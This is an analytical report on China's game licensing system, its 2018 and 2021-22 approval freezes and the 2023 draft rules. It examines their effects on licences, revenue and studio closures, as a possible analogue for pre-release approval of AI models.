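# China's game approval freezes and what they suggest about approving AI models before release

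## What is a Chinese game licence, and when did approvals stop?

In mainland China, a company needs a state licence before it can charge players for an online game. The licence is a publication number (*banhao*), a form of the ISBN used for books, and each one covers a single game. The regulator stopped issuing these numbers for about nine months in 2018 and again in 2021–22, both times without announcing when it would resume. China now also requires approval before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, and lawmakers elsewhere have proposed similar rules. Such rules might slow progress in what AI models can do, or they might mainly change who builds the models, where, and for whom. Approval of AI is too new to have a long record, so this report looks at the longer record for games. That evidence is indirect because games differ from AI models, and applying it to AI requires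 assumptions at every step.

### How a game gets its licence

Since 1 July 2016, publishers in China have needed approval before putting any new mobile game online. A notice from the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television (SAPPRFT, 2016), then the national media regulator, extended approval to every game that people download or play online on a phone or tablet. Publishers had until 1 October 2016 to obtain it for games already running. Prior approval of online games was already some years old by then; *万流归海 新章重塑* (许, 何 and colleagues, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, cites a 2009 notice on the subject.

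The studio that made a game usually cannot apply for its licence, because only a company with an online publishing permit may do so. *Online Publishing Service Management Rules* (2016), DigiChina's translation of regulations from February of that year, lists conditions for the permit that suit a publishing house better than a team of programmers. The company's legal representative must be a Chinese citizen living in China. Besides its managers, the company must employ at least eight people with state-recognised publishing qualifications. It must also have a system for checking content and keep its servers in China. Foreign companies and joint ventures cannot hold the permit, and a holder may not rent or sell it. Independent studios therefore sign up with a licensed publisher, which reviews the game, files the application and answers to the authorities for later updates, and foreign developers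 need a Chinese partner.

The publisher sends the file to the publishing office of its province, which checks it and passes it to the national regulator for a decision. For simple domestic games, the 2016 notice set deadlines of five working days for the province, ten for the national regulator and three more to pass on the answer. Simple games were puzzle, card, running or similar games with no story and no political, military, ethnic or religious theme. All other games took a longer track, for which the notice set no deadlines. *Comments on the Circular Regarding Mobile Game Publication Services Management* (Chen and Zhang, 2016) lists that track's requirements, including the full Chinese script, the list of words the game blocks, accounts that let reviewers into the game, and proof that its anti-addiction system works. A sequel, or an expansion that clearly changes the story or the characters,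 counts as a new game and must start the process again.

Real waits were longer than the deadlines suggest. By the time of the first freeze, approval took about three months for a domestic game and six to ten for an imported one, according to Caixin Global's *Video Game Studios in Crisis After Government Freezes Market*. The freezes added to this delay between finishing a game and earning revenue from it.

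Reviewers check games against the 2016 regulations, which prohibit content that harms national unity, spreads superstition, obscenity, gambling or violence, or endangers public morals and "the nation's excellent cultural traditions". These terms are broad and leave much to the reviewers' judgment. In the first week of the mobile rule, one developer said reviewers had refused his game over English words such as "mission start" and "warning", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Indie devs take aim at SAPPRFT regulations*.

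In April 2021 the regulator replaced some of this guesswork with marks. Newzoo's *Analyzing the Consumer and Market Impacts of Chinese Games Market Policies* (2022), from a games research firm, describes the system. At least two experts score each game from 0 to 5 under five headings:

- agreement with the government's values, its worldview and its view of history
- originality of design, with a bar on blatant copies
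- quality and artistry
- what the game teaches about Chinese culture and science, with deductions for factual mistakes
- completeness, meaning that the game runs smoothly as a finished package

The overall score is the average, with an adjustment of half a point after a general review, and a game needs a 3 to pass. Only the last heading resembles a technical test. The others concern taste and politics, and a studio cannot confidently test its own game against them beforehand.

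China enforces game licensing through the companies that distribute games. The 2016 notice requires firms that jointly operate a game to check that it has been approved, and phone makers must do the same before they preinstall it. Joint operators are often app stores and phone makers that take a share of the revenue, as 许 and colleagues point out, so the duty extends to app stores. Soon after the rule took effect, PocketGamer.biz reported that Apple's review form had a field where developers could enter the approval number. But Apple let many unlicensed games through for some years, and it did not remove unlicensed games that charged players from its Chinese store until 2020. Enforcement on iPhones was therefore much tighter in the second freeze than in the first. A company that publishes without approval can lose the income, be fined and, in serious cases, lose its own permit.

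Unlicensed games could always reach Chinese players. Newzoo found that games which earn money only from advertising could in practice be released without a licence, although the authorities fined three of them for it in June 2022. Of the 24 new titles among the hundred most downloaded iPhone games in China in 2021, seven had no licence. Players could also buy unapproved games, including Chinese ones, in yuan on the international version of Steam, the American online store for PC games. A freeze closed the main commercial route but left these others open, which affects any estimate of how much it suppressed.

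### The 2018 freeze

In March 2018 the central government broke up SAPPRFT and divided its work among separate bodies for the press, film, and radio and television. The press body, the National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA), took over game licensing. English-language reports of the time call it SAPP or GAPP. It sits under the Communist Party's Publicity Department, whereas SAPPRFT was under the cabinet. The NPPA also took over the Ministry of Culture's role in games, which had been to supervise their operation while SAPPRFT supervised their publication.

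Few people outside government knew which agency was in charge of game licensing. The South China Morning Post learned of the transfer from an education ministry document published on 30 August (*China's gaming regulator to restrict new games amid concerns over children's health*). When the newspaper phoned the broadcasting regulator, whose website still listed game licensing among its duties, a staff member confirmed that the responsibility had moved.

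By then regulators had issued no licences since the end of March. Bloomberg made the stoppage public on 15 August in *China Freezes Game Approvals Amid Agency Shakeup*, and Tencent, the country's largest games company, confirmed it the same day. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the question was when its games would get approval, not whether. Most accounts say approvals stopped in March, but AFP (2018), using the official online list, dated the last approvals to May for domestic games and February for imports. Such lists can trail decisions by weeks, which may explain the difference.

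The government gave no public explanation while the freeze lasted. Later the regulator said that the industry had grown faster than the state's capacity to supervise it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the government reshuffle had stopped approvals and that officials in new posts did not want to put their names to anything controversial. One of them added that regulators were worried about violence and gambling in some games. These accounts are compatible, but the cause matters if the freeze is used to test what stopping approvals does. If an administrative accident set it off, the freeze had little to do with how the industry was doing at the time, and what followed is easier to attribute to the freeze itself. The timing in March fits that explanation. The length fits it less well, since a reshuffle does not need nine months. However, the new regulator still had no director in December,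 according to Niko Partners' *A new Online Game Ethics Committee is formed in China*.

Policy also became stricter during the freeze. The document of 30 August was a plan by eight ministries to reduce short-sightedness among children, following a directive from President Xi Jinping. It committed the regulator to limiting the total number of online games and the number of new ones, and to finding ways to reduce the time minors spend playing them. On 7 December the state news agency, Xinhua (2018), announced an Online Game Ethics Committee of experts and scholars, set up under the guidance of the Publicity Department. The committee advises on contentious games but does not issue licences. Of the first 20 games it considered, it found 11 fit for release after changes and 9 unfit.

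Approvals resumed on 29 December 2018 with a list of 80 games. Most were local mobile titles, and none came from Tencent or its main rival, NetEase (Bloomberg, 2018).

In February 2019 the queue was so long that the regulator stopped taking new applications. Licences for games already in the queue kept coming out, so this was not another freeze, though some accounts call it one. GamesIndustry.biz's *China introduces new game approval process, limiting total approvals per year* reported 1,029 licences since approvals had resumed. Applications reopened on 22 April under stricter terms, including an annual limit that analysts put at about 5,000 games. The regulator would also refuse copies of existing games, games without "cultural value", and poker and mahjong games. Poker and mahjong games had made up 37% of approvals in 2017, according to Niko Partners figures reported by TechNode (2019).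 A comparison of licence counts before and after 2018 therefore reflects both the months without approvals and the permanent limits on what could be approved.

### The second freeze, 2021–22

From May 2019 the NPPA published a list of newly licensed games in the middle or at the end of most months, usually with 80 to 100 titles. The list of late July 2021 was the last that year, and the NPPA gave no notice that it would stop. Ye marked the hundredth day without a new list in the South China Morning Post article *China's video gaming industry on edge*. The regulator had still said nothing about the halt, and the head of the games company XD, which had four games awaiting approval, did not know when approvals would resume.

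Again, the only reasons came second-hand. People whom the Post described as familiar with the matter linked the slowdown to the campaign against gaming addiction among young people, and Newzoo reported that the purpose was to tighten the approval process. This time there was no agency reshuffle to explain the freeze. The regulator stopped approvals even though it had a working procedure and a three-month-old scoring system, so the second freeze looks much more like a decision about games than the first did.

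China started issuing game licences again in April 2022, as the government eased a wider crackdown on technology companies. This was between eight and nine months after the last list of approvals, which is why sources give both figures for the length of the freeze. Regulators approved only domestic games at first and resumed approving foreign ones in December 2022. In November 2022, Newzoo judged that the approval process had still not fully recovered and that China was becoming harder for foreign companies to enter.

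### The draft rules of December 2023

On 22 December 2023 the NPPA published a draft of general rules for the industry, *网络游戏管理办法* (2023) ("Measures for the Administration of Online Games"), and asked for comments by 22 January. The Ministry of Culture's regulation on running games had lapsed in 2019, and nothing of equal standing had replaced it.

Part of the draft dealt with practices that scarce licences had encouraged. 许 and colleagues describe companies that applied early and hoarded licences or rented them out, and others that ran what were in effect commercial services but called them tests. The draft would have required companies to launch a licensed game within a year unless they gave reasons, and would have banned lending or selling licences. It would also have limited tests of unlicensed games to 20,000 people, barred companies from charging testers, and required companies to delete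 the testers' data afterwards.

Investors focused on other articles of the draft, which prohibited rewards for logging in daily or for making a first or repeated payment, and required every game to set a spending limit for each user. Earlier spending limits had applied only to minors, but these would have covered adults, who are nearly all the paying customers. In its commentary, Han Kun considered the alarm overdone, since the draft named no amount and could have meant a cooling-off period for large payments. Kurtenbach (2023), in *China approves 105 online video games*, reported that Tencent closed 12% lower in Hong Kong and NetEase about 25% lower. Tencent's Hong Kong shares had lost 3.6% on the day Bloomberg revealed the 2018 freeze. The two falls are not strictly comparable, because Tencent's price had already been sliding for months in 2018, but a lasting limit on what a game may earn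 seems to have frightened shareholders more than a delay of unknown length.

The regulator retreated within days, saying it would study the objections, particularly those to the articles on spending and forced combat between players. On 25 December it announced licences for 105 games, including Tencent and NetEase titles, as a sign of support for the industry. In early January, *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games* (Lim, 2024) described the departure of an official at the centre of the affair. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website after the comment period ended. Licensing never stopped during the episode, so this was not a third freeze, and approvals have continued monthly since. *11月份205款国产游戏获批* (李, 2026) reported that the list of 30 November 2026 held 205 domestic games and 7 imported ones.

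### What else changed, and how to separate the causes

Games companies that did badly in 2018 or 2021 had problems besides missing licences. The table shows the licensing record alongside other events from the same months.

| Period | Licensing | Other changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to 29 December 2018 | No new licences | Party department takes over game regulation; Ministry of Culture tightens its own game registration; eight-ministry plan to limit games; Tencent restricts children's playing time |
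| February to April 2019 | Licences continue; no new applications until 22 April | Annual limit; refusal of poker, mahjong and copied games |
| April 2021 | Scoring system begins | |
| Late July 2021 to April 2022 | No new licences | State newspaper calls games "mental opium" (3 August); new limit on minors' playing time (1 September); over 200 companies sign a pledge on youth gaming (September); wider crackdown on technology firms |
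| December 2023 | Licences continue | Draft rules on spending and rewards |

The most important entry in the right-hand column is the limit on minors' playing time. On 30 August 2021, about five weeks after the last list, the NPPA ordered companies to let under-18s play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. China Daily's *防止未成年人沉迷网络游戏 国家出手了* (2021) gives the wording. The previous rule, from 2019, had allowed an hour and a half on ordinary days and three hours on holidays. Companies also had to check every account against the player's real identity. The new rule took effect on 1 September, so it was in force for nearly all of the second freeze.

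Economists have a standard way of separating a policy from whatever else was going on, and much of the evidence on the freezes depends on it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the policy affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

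Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese studios released 100 games in the year before a freeze and 60 in the year after, while Korean studios went from 100 to 90. The Chinese figures alone would give an estimate of 40 games lost to the freeze. The Korean decline suggests that Chinese releases would have fallen by 10 even without the freeze, perhaps because players everywhere were spending less, which lowers the estimate to 30.

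The subtraction works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe the same year without the freeze, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. The policy must also leave the comparison group unaffected, which is a problem with games because Korean and Japanese studios sell in China too. Nexon drew 45% of its revenue from Tencent in 2018, and its shares fell 5.9% after news of the freeze. If Chinese studios respond to a freeze by selling abroad, they also take customers from the foreign studios in the comparison group. Comparing Chinese firms that already have licences with those still waiting avoids this problem, but the firms that got their licences early may have been better run.

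The method also cannot separate the effects of two policies that hit the same firms at the same time. A comparison of Chinese and foreign studios across the autumn of 2021 would attribute to the freeze any effect of the new limit on minors' playing time. The resulting error may be modest for revenue, because Newzoo estimated that minors accounted for under 2% of spending in 2021. It could be much larger for decisions to found, fund or close a studio, which depend on what people expected the government to do next. In September 2021, both the freeze and the new limit gave people reason to expect tighter regulation.

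## How many games were lost, and did revenue fall?

Between 2017 and 2019, the number of new game licences in China fell by more than 80%, while the industry's revenue there rose 13%. Revenue has since fallen in only one year, 2022, and it passed its previous peak in 2023.

### Licences, revenue and players since 2017

Journalists and analysts count licences by adding up the NPPA's lists, so totals differ between sources. Revenue and player numbers come from reports by the China Audio-Video and Digital Publishing Association, a state-backed industry association. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO, 2023) collected the figures up to 2022 in its market survey *中国のゲームに関する市場調査*, and JETRO's 2026 edition continues them to 2024. The 2025 figures are from 杨 (2025), *锚定高质量发展*, in the China Securities Journal, and those for early 2026 are from Yicai Global's *China's Gaming Market Expands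 12% to USD28 Billion in First Half* (2026). Revenue here means sales to players in China and excludes what Chinese studios earn abroad.

| Year | Domestic licences | Imported licences | All licences | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Players (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | about 9,100 | 203.6 | +23.0% | 583 |
| 2018 | just under 2,000 | about 50 | 2,095 | 214.4 | +5.3% | 626 |
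| 2019 | 1,365 | 185 | 1,550 | 230.9 | +7.7% | 641 |
| 2020 | – | 97 | under 1,416 | 278.7 | +20.7% | 665 |
| 2021 | 679 | 76 | 755 | 296.5 | +6.4% | 666 |
| 2022 | 468 | 44 | 512 | 265.9 | −10.3% | 664 |
| 2023 | – | – | 1,075 | 303.0 | +13.9% | 668 |
| 2024 | 1,306 | 110 | 1,416 | 325.8 | +7.5% | 674 |
| 2025 (licences to November) | 1,532 | 92 | 1,624 | 350.8 | +7.7% | 683 |
| 2026 (licences to November, without September; revenue and players for the first half) | 1,707 | 62 | 1,769 | 188.5 | about +12% | 684 |

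The 2017 total of about 9,100 is an estimate based on the South China Morning Post's *Tencent and NetEase absent from 67 new video game approvals in China*, which reports that approvals fell 85% to 1,365 in 2019 after the first freeze. The 2018 total is a Niko Partners count reported by the industry news site Game World Observer, and the split comes from the data company Statista.

Some accounts put the number of licences in 2019 at 1,365 and others at more than 1,500. The two agree if the lower number covers only domestic games, because adding the 185 imported games JETRO reported brings the total to 1,550. These counts include no total for 2020, but the Post called the 1,416 licences in 2024 the most since 2019, so the 2020 total must be below 1,416.

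Two totals also circulate for 2021. *进口版号再发放，游戏板块业绩及估值或进一步修复* (方 and 田, 2022), from the broker Kaiyuan Securities, gives 767, citing the regulator's data. The Post's 679 for January to July and the 76 imported games that JETRO found on the official list add up to 755. The table uses 755 because both parts are traceable, and the gap of 12 makes little difference. Comparing 767 with the 468 licences of 2022, as 方 and 田 do, causes a larger error because 468 leaves out that year's 44 imported games. With imports counted in both years, the total fell from 755 to 512, or 32%, rather than 39%.

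### How many licences went missing

The regulator issued all its 2018 licences before the freeze, except for 80 in December. If approvals stopped at the end of March, that was about 670 a month, and nine more months at that rate would have produced about 6,000 licences. The regulator never made up this shortfall. It issued about 130 licences a month in 2019, and more than half of that year's total had come out by the time it reopened applications in April.

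The figure of 6,000 licences overstates how many games players would have missed. If poker and mahjong games had kept their 2017 share of 37%, they would have taken more than 2,000 of those licences, and companies would have hoarded or rented out some of the rest. The 2017 total may also be high because that was the first full year of the rule for mobile games, and some licences probably went to titles already on sale. Without poker and mahjong, the 2017 total is roughly 5,700, and the 2019 total is still 73% below that.

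The second freeze removed fewer licences than the first because the NPPA was already approving fewer games before it began. Between January and July 2021 the NPPA approved about 97 domestic games a month. At that rate it would have approved about 1,650 from August 2021 to December 2022, but it approved 468, a shortfall of nearly 1,200. Foreign games waited longer, with no new licences for a year and a half.

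### Why revenue kept growing

Most of the industry's income comes from games that already have licences, and a freeze does not touch those. A simple model by the economist Zhejian Wang, in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, shows how this works. Wang built it to study limits on children's playing time, but it suits licences too:

users now = ρ × users in the last period + new users

revenue = α × users now

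Here ρ is the share of users who stay from one period to the next, and α is the average revenue per user. A freeze changes neither for existing games and only removes the new users that new games would have attracted.

As an invented example, suppose an industry earns 100 a year. Existing games keep 90% of their revenue from one year to the next, and new games add 10. After a year without new games, revenue falls to 90. If new games then return at the normal rate, revenue is 91 the next year and about 92 the year after. A freeze therefore reduces revenue only a little at first, but the loss lasts long after licences return. In practice the loss starts even later, because studios can keep launching games that they licensed before the freeze.

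Long-lived games are important in China. Tencent calls a game evergreen if it earns over 4 billion yuan a year and has a large daily audience. According to JETRO, Tencent had 14 such games in 2024. Together they earned at least 56 billion yuan, equal to about a sixth of the Chinese market, though some of that came from abroad. Three of NetEase's long-running games had their best year ever in 2024.

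The lag helps to explain why revenue still grew 6.4% in 2021, although regulators issued no new licences in the last five months of the year. Revenue had grown 20.7% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when people stayed at home and played more. Most of the slowdown in 2021 was the end of that unusual boom, since growth that year was almost exactly the average of the 2018 and 2019 rates. The South China Morning Post's *China's video gaming crackdown* (2021) compared 2021 only with 2020, and linked the slowdown to the freeze and the new limit on minors' playing time.

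The first freeze fits the model less well. Revenue growth fell from 23% to 5.3% in 2018, the year of the freeze, and picked up slightly in 2019, when the lagged effect should have slowed it further. Something else probably slowed the market in 2018, perhaps the end of the rapid spread of mobile games. The number of players rose 7.3% that year, while average spending per player fell from 349 to 343 yuan. This could also be because some games drew players while waiting for permission to charge them, in which case part of the freeze's effect was immediate.

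### What happened in 2022

Revenue fell by 30.6 billion yuan in 2022, the first full year after the second freeze began. The number of players fell by only 0.3%, so almost all of the decline came from average spending per player, which fell from 445 to 400 yuan.

Revenue fell only in mobile games. JETRO's figures for the mobile share of the market imply that mobile revenue fell about 14%, from 225.5 to 193.1 billion yuan, while revenue from PC, console and other games rose about 3%. A shortage of new games would produce this pattern if mobile games lose their audience faster than PC games and so depend more on new releases. A weak economy alone would probably have hurt both kinds of game, although PC players may have been better able to keep spending.

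JETRO's survey lists several reasons for the fall. Players were less willing and less able to pay. Fewer new games appeared because large companies had become cautious about starting projects and small ones struggled to find investors. The survey also mentions the limits on minors, and it attributes the smaller number of players partly to the pandemic, which had held up new games. Some of the caution was probably an effect of the freeze, since investors had good reason to avoid small studios while nobody knew when approvals would resume.

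### How much demand the playing-time limit removed

The effect of the playing-time limit is easier to isolate, because the limit applied only to people under 18. Newzoo put minors' spending at under 2% of the total, so even if all of it had disappeared, the loss would have been about 6 billion yuan, a fifth of the fall in 2022. Newzoo's estimate may be too low, since children who borrow an adult's account appear in the data as adults. Two studies by Wang give a better idea of the limit's effect.

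*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare high school students aged 16 and 17, who were subject to the limit on minors' gaming, with those aged 18 and 19, who were not. The data come from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that Peking University runs every two years. The sample was small, with fewer than a thousand students of high school age in each round. In the working-paper version, the minors' daily internet use fell by 56 minutes relative to the older students after the limit took effect. Their grades and study time did not measurably improve, and Wang also found no robust gain in the mock university entrance exam scores of 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou.

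About a third of minors used a parent's account to get around the limit, according to reports that Wang cites. According to 杨, the industry association said in 2025 that over 70% had used adult accounts, but that over 70% also played for three hours a week or less. Wang describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete".

The other study, which contains the model above, measured money rather than time. Wang took estimates of daily revenue for the 1,500 highest-earning apps in Apple's Chinese store on 1 August 2021 and kept the 791 that stayed active for a year on either side of the limit. Wang identified the games among them by checking the NPPA's lists of licences. The study then compared games in each of Apple's age ratings with apps that were not games, from May 2021 to March 2022:

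| Age rating of the game | Change in revenue relative to other apps | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and over | +9.1% | No |
| 9 and over | −12.1% | Yes |
| 12 and over | −3.2% | No |
| 17 and over | +7.6% | Borderline |

Wang treats the rise in the oldest age category as statistically insignificant, but the margin of error makes it borderline. The ratings are based on a game's content, so they are only a rough guide to who plays it.

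Apps rated 9 and over made up at most about a fifth of the games in the sample. If they earned as much as the average game, a 12% fall in their revenue would cut total game revenue by about 2.5%. Adding the uncertain fall in revenue from games rated 12 and over brings the loss to about 4%. Wang's week-by-week estimates of about 20% and 10% for these two groups would roughly double that total.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The comparison group included social media and book apps, and revenue from book apps rose 23%, probably because some children switched to them. This makes the fall in game revenue look bigger than it was. But nearly the whole period after the limit was within the second freeze, so the games in the sample, which were all already on sale, faced fewer new competitors than usual. That would have supported their revenue and hidden part of the limit's effect.

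Researchers led by the University of York analysed 7 billion hours of play to study the looser 2019 limit and found no evidence that heavy play had decreased (*Effectiveness of video gameplay restrictions questioned in new study*, 2023). Their data covered players in general, so it could easily hide a change among children, and the 2021 limit was much stricter.

The playing-time limit probably reduced revenue by a few per cent. It was already in force for the last four months of 2021, so only part of that loss would appear in the fall from 2021 to 2022. The economy, the pandemic and the shortage of new games therefore probably caused most of the 10% decline.

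### The recovery

Revenue rose 13.9% in 2023, to 2% above its 2021 level, although the NPPA issued only 1,075 licences that year, about two-thirds of the 2019 total. If the shortage of new games had caused most of the fall, the lag between licensing and revenue would have made the recovery slow. The quick rebound suggests causes that reversed quickly, possibly including the strict pandemic controls that China ended in December 2022.

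Delayed games could also have produced some of the rebound. The big games that the NPPA approved in 2022 had been waiting for licences, and some had already succeeded abroad, so they could launch soon after approval and earn a lot at once. 方 and 田 expected both the reopening and the new licences to lift revenue, so national totals for 2023 do not show how much each contributed. The freeze probably deepened the 2022 decline, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the fall.

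Revenue has grown every year since. JETRO credits the 2024 growth to new hits, long-running games and small games that run inside chat apps. By 2025 revenue was 18% above its 2021 level. It would have been about 28% above that level if it had kept growing at 6.4% a year, its 2021 rate, though growth might have slowed anyway because the market had almost no new players. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose about 12% to 188.5 billion yuan, while the number of players grew by only 0.8%. An analyst told Yicai Global that leading companies and a few hit games had driven the increase.

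Licences have recovered too. The NPPA issued 1,147 from January to July 2026, including 1,110 for domestic games, according to 钛媒体's *7月197款游戏版号获批，年内累计发放1147个版号* (2026). In August it approved 209 domestic games, the largest monthly batch of the year up to then, according to 김's *中 8월 게임 판호 209종 승인* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. 韦's *今年10月共下发195款游戏版号* (2026) reports 183 domestic games in October, and in November there were 205. If September and December each bring about 200 licences, the year's total will be about 2,170. Niko Partners had forecast more than 2,300, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China approves 158 games in May as licensing pace accelerates in 2026* (2026).

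The NPPA's approvals of imported games, however, fell from 92 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 62 in the ten months of 2026 for which counts are available.

### Was the cut a phase or a lasting policy?

The drop in approvals during the second freeze now looks temporary. Since 2024 the NPPA has approved domestic games faster than it did in early 2021, and by autumn 2026 the extra licences had roughly made up for the 1,200 or so lost in 2021 and 2022. In *受益于版号常态化和景气修复，游戏行业持续复苏*, 刘 (2025), an analyst at First Capital Securities, attributed the faster pace to shorter reviews and trials of preliminary review by local authorities, and concluded that licences no longer held the industry back. But the newly approved games were not necessarily the ones that had been waiting, and the later licences did not help any studio that ran out of money in 2022.

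The cut in licences after the first freeze has lasted. Even 2,170 licences would be less than a quarter of the 2017 total, or about 38% of that total excluding poker and mahjong games. Comparisons often start too late to show this. JETRO describes the 2024 total as close to the "peak" of 2019, when the number had already fallen by more than 80%. Passing the 2018 total would also mean little, because the regulator issued nearly all of that year's licences in about three months.

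The low numbers are probably due to stricter review. They can't be due to the annual limit of about 5,000 games that analysts reported in 2019, because approvals have never come near it. In December 2021, during the second freeze, an official of the Publicity Department's publishing bureau told an industry conference that the government wanted to prevent "the disorderly expansion and the barbaric growth of capital" and to encourage well-made games with good themes. That sounds like a preference for fewer games. But the NPPA lists only the games that passed. Without the number of applications, it is impossible to tell how far the low numbers come from rejections and how far from studios no longer making the cheap games that used to fill the lists.

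## Which firms closed, and did the largest ones gain?

The most quoted figure about the freezes is that 14,000 Chinese game companies closed between July and December 2021. Many of these companies were not studios, and more than half would probably have closed without a freeze, so the figure is not, as readers often assume, a count of studios that failed because regulators would not license their games.

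### What the 14,000 closures were

Securities Daily, a state-run newspaper, published the number at the end of December 2021, using data from Tianyancha, a company that turns China's public business registers into a searchable database. The South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown* then reported it in English, and other foreign outlets repeated the Post's report. According to the Post, the companies that had deregistered since July included merchandising, advertising and publishing firms as well as small studios.

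Ye (2020), in *China's gaming sector rebounds after regulatory hit*, explained that Tianyancha counted every company with the word "game" in its name, brands or description as a game company. By that definition, China had 260,000 game companies in mid-2020, which could include esports cafés and sellers of gaming chairs.

Few of these companies had a newly licensed game. 李 and 路 (2021), in *20 年出海收入同比增 33%，大厂新游上线表现优异*, a report from the broker Guoyuan Securities, counted 1,405 licences in 2020, which went to 690 operating companies, or roughly one for every 375 companies on Tianyancha's list. The 14,000 companies that left the register in the second half of 2021 were ten times as many as the games licensed in 2020, so most cannot have been studios with a recent licence, even if a different studio made each game. Some may have been working on a first game, and others may have sold services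 to studios.

Other outlets changed the claim as they repeated it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Around 14,000 studios in China shut down amid ongoing licensing freeze* described all the companies as development studios. SiliconANGLE's *China gaming crackdown forces 140,000 game developers out of business* (2022) added a zero to both this figure and the Post's figure for 2020. Closing 140,000 companies would have removed more than half of those on Tianyancha's list.

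The comparison with 2020 is more useful than the total. The Post reported 18,000 closures that year, or 1,500 a month, although the NPPA was issuing licences normally and revenue grew by a fifth. Ge (2022), in *Over 14,000 Chinese Game-Related Companies Ceased Operation in the Last Five Months*, spread the 14,000 over five months, which gives 2,800 a month. Counting six months gives about 2,300. Closures therefore ran 56% to 87% above the 2020 rate. At that rate, 7,500 to 9,000 companies would have closed in the same period, so 5,000 to 6,500 closures were extra.

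The freeze may not have caused all of the extra closures. The limit on minors' playing time and the wider crackdown on technology companies came in the same months. The number of game companies had also been growing, which alone would raise the number that close. A difference-in-differences estimate would need monthly closure counts for similar companies outside games, but the newspaper reports covered only game companies.

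Deregistration, the removal of a company from the business register, is also an imperfect sign of failure. A studio may own several legal entities and can deregister a dormant one without dismissing anyone. The count excludes studios that have dismissed their staff but not completed the paperwork.

### Closures after 2018, and new companies

Other counts exist for the years around the freezes, but they come from different databases and use different definitions.

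| Period | What the source counted | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | Game companies that closed (state television, CCTV) | over 28,000 | about 1,170 |
| 2020 | Game companies that closed (Securities Daily) | 18,000 | 1,500 |
| July to December 2021 | Game-related companies that closed (Tianyancha) | about 14,000 | 2,300–2,800 |
| January to June 2020 | New game-related companies (Tianyancha) | over 22,000 | about 3,700 |
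| 2019 | New mobile game companies (Qichacha) | 1,282 | 107 |
| 2020 | New mobile game companies (Qichacha) | 572 | 48 |
| 2021 | New mobile game companies (Qichacha) | 464 | 39 |

The closure figures don't show how many companies the first freeze closed. Journalists have cited the 28,000 closures of 2018 and 2019 as evidence of its effect, but the recorded monthly rate was higher in 2020, when there was no freeze. CCTV may have used a narrower definition than Tianyancha. Some studios that ran out of money in 2018 may have stayed on the register until 2020, and the pandemic probably closed others.

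The number of new companies is even less certain. Ye reported more than 22,000 new game-related companies in the first half of 2020 and took this as a sign that the market was still attracting newcomers. But the article gave no figure for the same months of 2019, so the number could have risen or fallen.

Tianyancha's total is odd too. The number of game companies rose by just over 9% to 260,000 in those six months, an increase of about 22,000. That is almost exactly the number of new companies, which implies almost no closures, yet 18,000 companies closed that year. Either nearly all of them closed in the second half, or the total includes companies that no longer exist.

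Qichacha, a rival database, has a much narrower count. *The Number of Newly Registered Chinese Mobile Game Companies Fell by 19%* (Li, 2022) used its figures to report that the number of new mobile game companies fell by 55% in 2020 and by a further 19% in 2021. The steeper fall came in 2020, which had no freeze, and may have been a delayed response to the stricter approval rules of 2019 or an effect of the pandemic. *新冠疫情下中国创业市场分析* (2021), a Tsinghua University study of new businesses during the pandemic, found that company registrations in China rose by 7.9% in 2020 but fell in culture, sport and entertainment.

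The two databases' figures for 2020 differ by a factor of at least 38, and the databases define "game company" differently. Neither published monthly figures that would show whether registrations dropped when approvals stopped. The effect of the freezes on the number of new studios is therefore unknown. This matters for judging the policy because a count of closures leaves out studios that were never founded.

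### Why small studios were exposed

An executive at a medium-sized game company told Caixin Global in late 2018 that about a dozen friends in the business were short of money and that some had come close to bankruptcy. The executive worried most about start-ups that had staked nearly everything on a single game. Without a licence, such a company could not find out whether players would like its game.

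Suppose, with invented numbers, that a studio has 4 million yuan in the bank and spends 600,000 yuan a month on its 30 employees. Its only game is finished and waiting for a licence. The money would last 6.7 months, which is shorter than either freeze. The studio would need 5.4 million yuan to survive nine months, and 1.8 million more to cover the three months that an ordinary review took in 2018.

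The regulator did not say when the freeze would end, which made the problem worse. A studio that knew on the first day that it faced a nine-month wait could halve its costs at once, and 4 million yuan would then last over 13 months. A studio that did not know might keep everyone for four months in the hope of news and then halve its costs, in which case the money would run out after 9.3 months. If it waited five months to cut, the money would run out after 8.3 months, before the wait ended. Investors and lenders faced the same uncertainty, so a studio could not easily raise money.

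Suppose a large publisher has 40 licensed games that together bring in 20 million yuan a month, and its monthly costs are 15 million. If revenue from those games falls by 10% a year, they still bring in about 18.5 million yuan a month after nine months without a release. The publisher's profit falls by about 30%, but it has no reason to close.

In January 2021, six months before the second freeze, 李 and 路 listed the games that several publicly traded companies planned to release and marked which ones already had licences. G-bits had licences for 8 of its 12 planned games. Perfect World, one of the largest companies after Tencent and NetEase, had them for 4 of 18. 37 Interactive had none for its 12 games on the list, though it held licences for at least two others. These companies could still obtain licences until July, so they were probably in a somewhat better position when the freeze began.

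The risk fell unevenly between publishers and studios. For example, other studios had made 11 of the 12 games G-bits planned to release. If one of those games had to wait for a licence, G-bits had 11 others, but the studio that made it might have had nothing else to sell.

### Larger companies cut staff

Large companies also cut staff in late 2021. Li reported in *China's refusal to approve new games forces gaming companies to cut staff* that Perfect World had dismissed several hundred people in the fourth quarter and planned to cut up to 1,000 of the 4,000 posts in its research and development department over the following months. The video site Bilibili and the search company Baidu also cut jobs in their games divisions.

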